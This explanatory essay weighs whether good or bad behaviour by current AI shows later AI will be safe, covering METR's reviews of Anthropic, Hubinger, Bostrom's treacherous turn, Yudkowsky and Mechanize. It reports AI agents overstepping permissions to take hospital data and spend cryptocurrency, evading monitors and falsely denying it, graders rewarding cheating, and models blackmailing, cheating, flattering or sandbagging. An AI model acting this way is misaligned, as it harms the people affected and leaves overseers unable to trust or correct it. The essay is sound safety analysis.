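Some people blame the incidents on human carelessness. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how each alarming report leads to "debunkings" that blame poor programming or weak security. (The title refers to people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Its two writers, who have long been sceptical of predictions that technology will bring disaster, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They add that software can do terrible damage without volition.

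Anthropic once took a similar view of its own models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the blog thezvi, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. He objects that Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' hacking incidents came from misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled it better.

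Misconfiguration can explain how an agent could reach a system it should not have touched, but not why the agent used that access. This was a failure of alignment whether or not the agent had a will of its own, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to spend strangers' money.

Forlini quotes an essay of 11 September in which Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argues that automated graders may have rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating during training. When a grader misses a cheat, the model is still rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again. The hospital case fits this explanation, because the AI grader did not consistently flag what the agent had done. So does the case of 6 October, in which a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports.

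If Bengio is right, better grading should make agents more aligned, and OpenAI says it has improved its grading. But companies increasingly need AI to grade AI, because people cannot read everything the models produce, and an AI grader can have the same faults as the model it grades.

The incidents fit the optimists' theory poorly in one respect. The agent that took the hospital data and the one that spent the cryptocurrency both wrote in their reasoning that they might lack permission or be acting unethically, and then continued. Misunderstanding what people wanted does not explain this well. But in each case the agent was trying to finish a task that someone had given it. The incidents are good evidence that today's agents sometimes put the task above the rules, but weak evidence that they have lasting goals of their own.

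The two monitoring cases are harder to classify. OpenAI says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation" and is still trying to determine whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

The optimists were right that written reasoning can reveal a good deal. The doubts about permission were in the logs, but OpenAI took about three months to discover the cryptocurrency case, for example.

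### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company's own risk assessment can include evidence that never becomes public, such as internal tests and logs. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised one of its risk ratings, which covers models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

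Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the new ratings, bases its argument about misalignment on several claims. It says the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also says the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Other claims are about safeguards, such as the monitoring of models that Anthropic's staff use.

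The third claim rests partly on Anthropic's experience with its earlier models. This is a track-record argument, like the one from AlphaFold, but much stronger because the old and new models are so alike. Anthropic still lists as a limitation that the models' abilities and tendencies might "change suddenly with scale".

METR, the evaluation group, reviewed the misalignment argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It worked only from the internal version of the report and called its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

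Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

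So METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating while disagreeing about much of the argument for it.

### Why the reason matters

A catastrophe of this kind happens only if a model is misaligned, it is capable of causing the catastrophe, and safeguards fail to stop it. Multiplying the probabilities of these three conditions gives a rough estimate of the risk. The table shows two invented models with the same risk today, and how that risk changes when their successors are much more capable.

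| | Model that is safe because it is weak | Model that is safe because it is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is misaligned | 20% | 0.2% |
| Chance it is capable of causing a catastrophe | 0.5% | 50% |
| Chance the safeguards fail | 50% | 50% |
| Risk today | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk when the chance that it is capable is 50% | 5% | 0.05% |

The risk from the first model rises a hundredfold, while the second model already has the higher capability. We cannot tell from a year without a catastrophe which model we have, because such a year has a probability of 99.95% with either. METR's reassurance is closer to the first column. It is a good reason not to worry much about the July 2026 models, but it applies to later models only if they are similarly limited.

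Alignment can also be a temporary reason, since a more capable successor may be harder to align. But companies are trying to make models more aligned, whereas they are working to remove the limits on capability.

They are removing those limits quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main estimate, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A limit on capability that would have lasted four years at the old pace would last about two at the new one.

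Anthropic also finished training a successor to the best of the July models in August or September, so the review was already slightly out of date when METR published it in October. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot that covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has the same problem because its assessment window closed on 16 March, before most of OpenAI's published incidents.

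METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) follows the same pattern as the verdict on misalignment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the acceleration, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the assessment "is missing too much". It also reports that people who worry about an AI takeover have become much more alarmed, though most of them still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away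 than a few months away.

### Ruthenis's argument that current AI tells us almost nothing

A more radical view is that nobody can learn much about controlling powerful AI from language models, whether they behave well or badly. The best-known statement of this view, Thane Ruthenis's post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), drew many objections.

Ruthenis starts from the reason people first feared AGI. Humans can plan in private, deceive each other and steer events towards their goals, and cleverer people tend to be better at this. People feared a system that would do the same with more intelligence and different values, so the only known members of its reference class are humans and some human groups.

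Optimists had argued that language models contain no hidden planner of this kind and that training would never create one. Ruthenis agreed but concluded that language models were not on the way to AGI. He thought they could not plot because they could not plan in the way that would let them transform science, and that giving them this ability would also remove their safety.

He worried most about a researcher who correctly concludes that language models are safe, then improves the design to overcome some limitation. The researcher keeps relying on the old conclusion without noticing that the improvement has removed one of its premises. Engineers face the same problem when they rely on a system's track record after changing the system, but with language models nobody knows which property the record depended on.

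One objection in the comments was that AI need not be qualitatively smarter than people to transform society. Cheap systems with human-level ability, running at a hundred times human speed, could do more alignment research in a year than people had ever done. Ruthenis's argument might then be correct about superhuman planners but not apply to the systems that matter first. A defender of the argument replied that a human-level AI could also be dangerous if it could plot in private.

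The same critic questioned the link between ability and hidden planning. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece takes a single run through its network, called a *forward pass*. A model might be unable to plan much in one pass but do very well by reasoning step by step in writing, where people can read it. The critic estimated a chance of around 15% that AI could automate research without being able to plan secretly, and another commenter thought the chance was much higher. The defender agreed that reliable written reasoning would be a great help but doubted that developers were on course to have it.

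The critic did not dispute the modest version of the thesis, that the absence of catastrophic misalignment in ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate but mostly stood by it. The critic also expected researchers to learn a lot from current AI by deliberately creating models with bad traits and studying them.

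### How the premise has fared

Ruthenis thought that language models made a thousand times larger with the same training methods would still not "grow agency", and he expected them to do nothing really interesting in science. Three years later, systems built on language models work for days with little supervision, and Claude has helped to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Helping with a proof is not the same as inventing a new field alone, which was his example, but these systems do far more than he expected.

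Companies also now use far more reinforcement learning on long tasks than they did when he wrote. He could therefore reply that researchers removed the limit, as he predicted, and that the behaviour he warned about followed, with agents breaking into databases and denying that they had removed their monitors. The evidence partly supports this reply. AI systems have become more capable and begun to behave more dangerously at the same time, but their behaviour is much less purposeful than the hidden plotting he had in mind, and some of it appeared in notes that people could read.

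His conclusion that current AI provides nearly no data is now harder to defend. It depended on AGI being a different kind of system from language models, but companies are now building general agents by training language models further. The behaviour of language models is data about at least their immediate successors. It would become much less relevant if a new design replaced them, and nobody can rule that out.

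### Whether each generation can align the next

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued in November 2025 that alignment remained hard and unsolved, although he thought the models of the time were quite well aligned. In his view, the hard parts of the problem had not yet appeared. People could still check most of a model's work, so nobody knew whether alignment methods would keep working once people could no longer do so. The misaligned characters that models sometimes adopted were easy to recognise, but he expected those of more capable models to be subtler. He also thought that training on long tasks might reward a model for gathering resources and preserving itself.

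Hubinger gave each of these routes to catastrophe a probability below 50%, and he did not expect any single model to seize power. He mainly feared that a misaligned model would help design its successor and align the successor to itself instead of to people. This matters more as AI does more of the research. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" at Anthropic, though people still direct the work.

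Optimists reply that the same chain can pass on good values. An aligned model can help people oversee the next one, which is only slightly smarter, and that model can help with the one after it. They expect companies to correct mistakes along the way, as engineers do after a bridge collapses, because no single new model would be powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible.

Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope but doubted that the steps would stay small. His critics answered that the size of a step depends on how it is measured. If the length of task that AI can complete grows from one hour to two, then four, then eight, the gap in hours doubles with each model, but each model is still only one doubling ahead of the last. Hubinger thought the gap in hours was closer to what an overseer faces, because people cannot always divide a long piece of work into short pieces and check each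 one.

Suppose each new model has some chance of being misaligned without anyone noticing, and that once this happens, every later model is misaligned too.

| Chance that a step fails | All well after 5 models | All well after 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1% every time | 95% | 90% |
| 5% every time | 77% | 60% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling each time | 97% | 28% |

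After five models, the last row still looks better than a constant 1% chance of failure per model, so people would not discover the problem in time from a run of good results. Training ten models may not take long. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. Optimists would object that people will notice and repair many of the failures, and that would help a great deal. If people caught and repaired half of the failures in the third row, the chance that all is well after ten models would rise from 60% to 78%.

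People also disagree about how many they would catch. Hubinger doubted that monitoring a model's written reasoning would reveal much sabotage of research, because a model could spoil an experiment with a small change that needs little thought. A critic replied that a saboteur that can't write anything down is far more limited, especially if other people or models check the work and sometimes set traps for it.

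The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of this exchange, and they favour Hubinger on one point. In the hospital case, an AI model grading another model's work did not reliably flag an offence that was fairly plain from the agent's own notes. The grader failed because of its training, not a lack of intelligence, so the problem may be easy to fix. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems, so the optimists' chain, in which AI does most of the overseeing, had hardly any track record.

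## Whether good behaviour so far can show that later AI is safe

Hubinger feared that misalignment could pass from one model to the next while every result still looked good. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had argued more generally that people may learn little from even a perfect record if an AI has something to gain from behaving well.

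### When smarter stops being safer

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints a story in which Bostrom makes the argument. Over the years, AI gradually comes to control trains, cars and military vehicles. It mostly works, but occasionally a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace these accidents to poor judgement by the AI. Companies build smarter systems, which crash less often and hit fewer bystanders. People conclude from good data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

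Then a group of researchers comes close to building a general AI. They test it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. By now it is hard for anyone to object, because earlier alarms have proved false, the trend is clear, and the test results are excellent. Whole industries and many scientific careers also depend on going ahead. The researchers let the AI out, with disastrous results.

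The truck crashed because it was not clever enough to do what its makers wanted. Greater ability fixes that kind of failure but, as the UN panel warned, can make a wrong goal more dangerous. While an AI with such a goal is weak, it does best to cooperate, because otherwise people would change it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to win a conflict, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this change from cooperation to conflict the *treacherous turn*. All the evidence that smarter AI is safer came from systems that were too weak to win such a conflict.

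The story shows that a good trend is compatible with disaster. Whether disaster is likely depends on three further claims in Bostrom's book, which Danaher (2015) identifies in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Bostrom holds that the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources that people need. Someone who rejects one of these claims can accept the story about cars and still expect the general AI to behave well.

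### A planned turn and an unplanned one

In the simplest treacherous turn, the AI behaves well so that people will keep it running and give it more power. Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expected its programmers to replace it with a system with similar goals. It might then break down on purpose, in a way that gave the engineers a false insight and made them trust the next system more. Even an honest investigation of the failure would then mislead people. But the AI would have to predict the engineers' reasoning very well, so this possibility matters only for extremely capable systems.

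In Bostrom's other example, an AI starts with no hidden plan, only the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving good answers, being pleasant and earning money, and it does these things better as it improves. Eventually it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would produce happiness more reliably. It acts on this idea if it is already too strong to stop, and otherwise it may hide the idea until it is.

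A lie detector, or a careful reading of the AI's written reasoning, might expose a planned turn. It would find nothing wrong with the sponsor's AI in the early years, because that AI has no such plan to hide until it thinks of the electrodes. It becomes more likely to think of something like them as it becomes able to consider more options. Suppose one in every 10,000 possible plans satisfies the goal as written while defeating its purpose. An AI that can consider 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that can consider 10,000 has a 63% chance.

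Chemists catch reward hacking by drug-design models when they make the molecules the models propose. People could also discover the electrode problem early by asking a weaker AI what it would do if it had more options, though the weaker AI might not be able to work out the answer.

### Danaher's dilemma

In a paper, John Danaher accepted most of Bostrom's argument for the sake of discussion and examined one step of it. Critics had proposed keeping a new AI in a closed environment, testing it many times in realistic situations and releasing it only if it behaved well throughout. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI would also behave well in order to get out.

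Danaher noticed that some religious philosophers argue in the same way. Atheists often argue from evils that seem to serve no purpose. William Rowe's example is a deer that dies in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and a perfectly good and all-powerful god would not allow pointless suffering. *Sceptical theists* answer that people know too little about the possible goods and evils to judge whether an evil is pointless. Danaher thinks they and Bostrom both defend a belief about a being of superior intelligence by denying that we can infer how things are from how they seem, although Bostrom rejects an inference from apparent good rather than apparent evil.

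Sceptical theism seems to undermine our reasons to help people who are suffering. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. For all the theist knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good, so it is unclear why the theist should help. Critics conclude that anyone who accepts sceptical theism should be morally paralysed, and that this is a reason to reject it. Its defenders deny that it has this consequence.

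Danaher argues that accepting the treacherous turn has a similar drawback. Bostrom says that an AI might hide its abilities as well as its goals, for example by deliberately failing the harder tests, and might disguise its thinking if it suspected that programmers were monitoring it. If so, Danaher asks how we know that no existing system has already done this. His examples, from 2015, are Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz.

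One possible response is that it is absurd to dismiss good behaviour as evidence of later safety, since engineers constantly infer from a machine's past behaviour how it will behave, and they are usually right. Danaher compares the treacherous turn to David Hume's argument that past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. We can accept Hume's logic and still plan for tomorrow. On this view, Bostrom should abandon or revise the idea of the treacherous turn, and developers should continue with cautious testing. They could still worry about AI that deceives people, but not about every imaginable deception.

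The opposite response accepts the conclusion and goes further than Bostrom did. Possibilities seem outlandish to us because we are used to what beings like ourselves can do, and a superintelligence would not have our limits. If Bostrom is right, Danaher says, we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the treacherous turn. Pointing to AI's benefits does not help, because short-term benefits cannot show that the AI will be good for us in the long term.

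Danaher finds a reason to be more sceptical about AI than about God. If God created and sustains everything, everything we observe is some evidence of God's intentions. We would know an AI mainly from its behaviour in an artificial test environment, which is much weaker evidence.

He does not choose between the two responses. He concludes that people in this debate need to agree on a *modal standard*, a rule about how probable or plausible a possibility must be to count in an argument.

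### What a clean test is worth

Good behaviour can still be evidence that an AI is safe when a treacherous turn is possible, though the evidence is weaker. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being aligned before testing. If it is misaligned, it may give itself away in tests, or it may be able and inclined to hide. Passing the tests rules out the first possibility but cannot distinguish an aligned AI from one that hides perfectly, so the chance that the AI is aligned rises above 50% but does not reach 100%.

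| Chance that the AI, if misaligned, would hide it perfectly | Chance that it is aligned after a long series of clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

The figures in the second column are upper limits, however many clean tests a system passes. Watson belongs in the first row, or below it, because a program built to answer quiz questions could not form a plan about the people testing it. So one can accept Bostrom's argument without distrusting Watson. The argument applies fully only to a system that could deceive its testers every time.

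Today's general-purpose models often recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues report, but they don't always hide their reasoning. The OpenAI agents that broke rules in 2026 wrote their doubts in notes that people could read. Developers can study how well a model hides its reasoning, and should use the findings to decide how far to trust its good behaviour. Bostrom's point about deliberate failure applies here too, because a capable enough model could pretend to be bad at hiding its reasoning. The findings are therefore most reliable for models too weak to pretend well.

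### The gap between before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that engineers can test their methods only while AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. Once AI can do both, they argue, those methods have to work on the first try.

This argument applies even to an AI that doesn't plot. Its only premises are that conditions will change and that nobody can run a realistic test of the new ones, because a failure would leave no one to learn from it. The sponsor's AI would therefore be dangerous even if it had never hidden anything.

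Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, illustrates the problem with failures in fields that engineers understand much better than AI. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, had test chambers on Earth and knew the physics very well, but no test had reproduced those eleven months.

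The Viking 1 lander shows how a method of correcting mistakes can itself fail. Engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, after it had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive a correction.

Yudkowsky also argues that lending someone ten dollars cannot show whether they can be trusted with a billion. They may return the money because they are honest, or because ten dollars is not worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that cannot win a conflict may behave well because it is safe, or because it would lose.

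These examples show why a failure would be final, but not how probable one is. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter points out that both sides in a war get only one try, and one side often succeeds. When Germany invaded France in 1940, for example, each country had only one chance to succeed. Yudkowsky expects failure for other reasons, above all his claim that developers understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood space.

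### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

Matthew Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, wrote a reply to the book. They have a commercial stake in the answer because their work is to automate jobs, and they begin by mentioning that critics say this work will destroy the world. Their stake is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not make the claims false.

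Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares support their main claim with parables and analogies and almost no experiments. They argue that no observation today can count against a theory of how AI training works if the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They call this approach closer to theology than to science. Danaher made a religious comparison ten years earlier, but he wrote that he wanted to strengthen the case for worrying about AI by finding its faults.

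Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept the description. In *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, on the book's website, they write, "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways." That can be reasonable. We can predict that an ice cube in a warm room will become a puddle without predicting the shapes it takes as it melts. But we trust that prediction because many experiments support our theory of heat, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for comparable evidence about AI.

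Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they say that an AI with such drives would behave much like a truly helpful one in typical cases, so they look at unusual ones. Their examples include a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to an extreme degree.

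Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the examples fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the preferences of a mature AI are almost impossible to predict. It is less reassuring about safety because, as one commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* notes, a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

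Another commenter there disputes that cheating by AI counts as a successful prediction by MIRI, because researchers had known about such cheating long before. In a 1998 experiment, a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. Its makers rewarded progress towards the target but did not penalise riding away from it, so the program rode in circles. A prediction that almost everyone in the field would have made gives little support to any one school of thought.

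Still, if strange behaviour in unusual cases counts in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares, its absence would have counted against them, by the averaging rule for evidence. If models had grown more capable for ten years without behaving this way, Yudkowsky and Soares should have become less confident. So their theory is not strictly unfalsifiable, although they have not said how much better models would have to behave to change their minds.

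Barnett and colleagues expect the ordinary cycle of testing and repair to keep working as AI becomes more powerful, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail once AI can overpower people. Where the two theories make the same predictions about weaker systems, the behaviour of those systems can't be evidence for one theory over the other.

Barnett and colleagues think their opponents have the greater burden of proof. They give the example of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should take that seriously without specific evidence. The example works because we have long experience of coworkers, and they almost never poison people. We have no such experience of AI that could seize power and get away with it. Neither side has a comparable base rate to rely on, so the lack of direct evidence is a reason to avoid extreme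 confidence in either direction. This counts most heavily against Yudkowsky and Soares, who are more confident and call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours.

People who doubt that good behaviour so far shows later AI is safe could still be justified if their theoretical argument were strong enough. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring and produced creatures that enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of what a brain learns. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly, so they think the result should be much closer to what the trainers intended. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is wrong, and where the child will very probably come to think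 so too.

A commenter answers that trainers adjust all those connections using a simple score and a standard update rule, both of which would fit easily into a genome, rather than choosing each connection individually. In practice, the trainers' control is therefore much coarser than the number of connections suggests. The evolution comparison is still a reason for concern, but not for near-certainty.

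### Whether growth will be gradual enough

Barnett and colleagues' more practical objection is that there may be no sharp line between before and after. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which could not conquer the world either. They expect AI to pass through many such intermediate stages, at which people can notice problems and correct them. They say OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* adds that we should see more and worse accidents well before any AI can kill everyone.

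One reply in the comments on *A non-review* is that continuous change still leaves a difference between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay an attacker for at least three days, but the Germans came through faster. The invasion was gradual, one battalion after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between the first and the last.

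Yudkowsky thinks that people will learn from earlier AI but not enough, though people often take him to mean that experiments on weaker AI are useless. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky slides between saying that the critical attempt must succeed the first time and saying that nobody can learn anything beforehand. Yudkowsky denies the second claim. Several commenters on *Irretrievability* conclude that the real disagreement is about how many of the lessons from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones.

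A simple model separates this question from the speed of progress. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers' methods contain 20 flaws that would matter in an AI able to overpower people, and that each flaw still present in such an AI has a 30% chance of proving fatal. Some of the flaws cause visible trouble in weaker systems, and others appear only in very powerful ones.

| Flaws that appear only in very powerful AI | Chance of survival if slow progress lets people repair all the other flaws | Chance of survival if fast progress lets them repair only half of the others |
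|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 49% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 24% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.5% |

Barnett and colleagues in effect expect slow progress and few hidden flaws, while Yudkowsky expects many hidden flaws. Slow progress helps in every row, but less as the number of hidden flaws grows. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, one commenter guesses that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. That is a large benefit, but if the risk was high to begin with, it would still be substantial.

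An important question is whether deception appears early enough to study. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, has suggested that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would expose a flaw that might otherwise stay hidden. The OpenAI agent that falsely denied removing its own monitor may be the kind of warning Marks had in mind, though OpenAI does not yet know why it did so.

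The 2026 incidents also add to the record that Barnett and colleagues cite, which ended with GPT-5. They said the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as cheating for reward, and much of what the agents did fits that description. But developers did not catch the problems before the agents broke into other organisations' systems. Testing and repair are still working in the sense that OpenAI has tightened its controls, but it is less clear that they are keeping up with the problems.

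### A climb to Armageddon

In Bostrom's story, the AI's good record leads the researchers to release it. A record of safety can therefore cause a disaster as well as being poor evidence of whether one will happen. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn this possibility into an argument against many safety measures.

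They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. A few feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a broken bone into a death. They argue similarly that AI is certain to fail seriously eventually, defining a serious failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes. Since we should not do things that we expect to make matters worse, they conclude that we should not take those measures.

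Cappelen and colleagues do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is wrong.

Suppose AI passes through four levels of power. At each of the first three levels, it has a 50% chance of failing without a certain safety measure and a 10% chance with it. At the fourth level, it is certain to fail with or without the measure.

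| Power when AI first fails | Deaths | Chance without the measure | Chance with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate | 1 million | 25% | 9% |
| High | 100 million | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Extreme | 8 billion | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Average deaths | | 1.0 billion | 5.8 billion |

The measure works well at every level where people can test it, yet it makes the average outcome almost six times worse. This result assumes that the measure is useless at the fourth level. If it also cut the chance of failure there from 100% to less than about 17%, it would save lives on average.

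Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much, because every safety measure depends on people and equipment that can fail. They also think that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse would do more harm the later it came.

These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not make failure certain. A constant 1% risk each year would give about a 63% chance of failure within a century and make failure certain eventually. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all time would be only about 2%. Failure can therefore remain unlikely without perfect safety, as long as the risk keeps falling quickly. Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it can.

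The argument also assumes that an early failure would do some good. If developers carried on as before after 10,000 deaths, AI would reach the fourth level anyway, and the safety measure would at least have prevented the smaller disaster. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but we should still save the village. They reply that a later AI catastrophe, unlike the later attacks in this example, is not inevitable, and that an early disaster might lead to precautions. Some of the concerned forecasters in the 2023 study also thought so, and lowered their estimates of catastrophe after imagining smaller ones.

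Some kinds of safety work can speed up AI development. Training that makes a chatbot polite and reliable also makes it easier to sell, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI which seems safe will attract more money and develop faster. Other kinds, such as looking inside a model for hidden goals, could have the opposite effect if they revealed a problem early and led people to stop.

Yudkowsky recommends that we stop building more powerful AI. A commenter on *A Climb to Armageddon* says the paper's climbing comparison fits this measure very badly. A pause does not help anyone climb higher. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.
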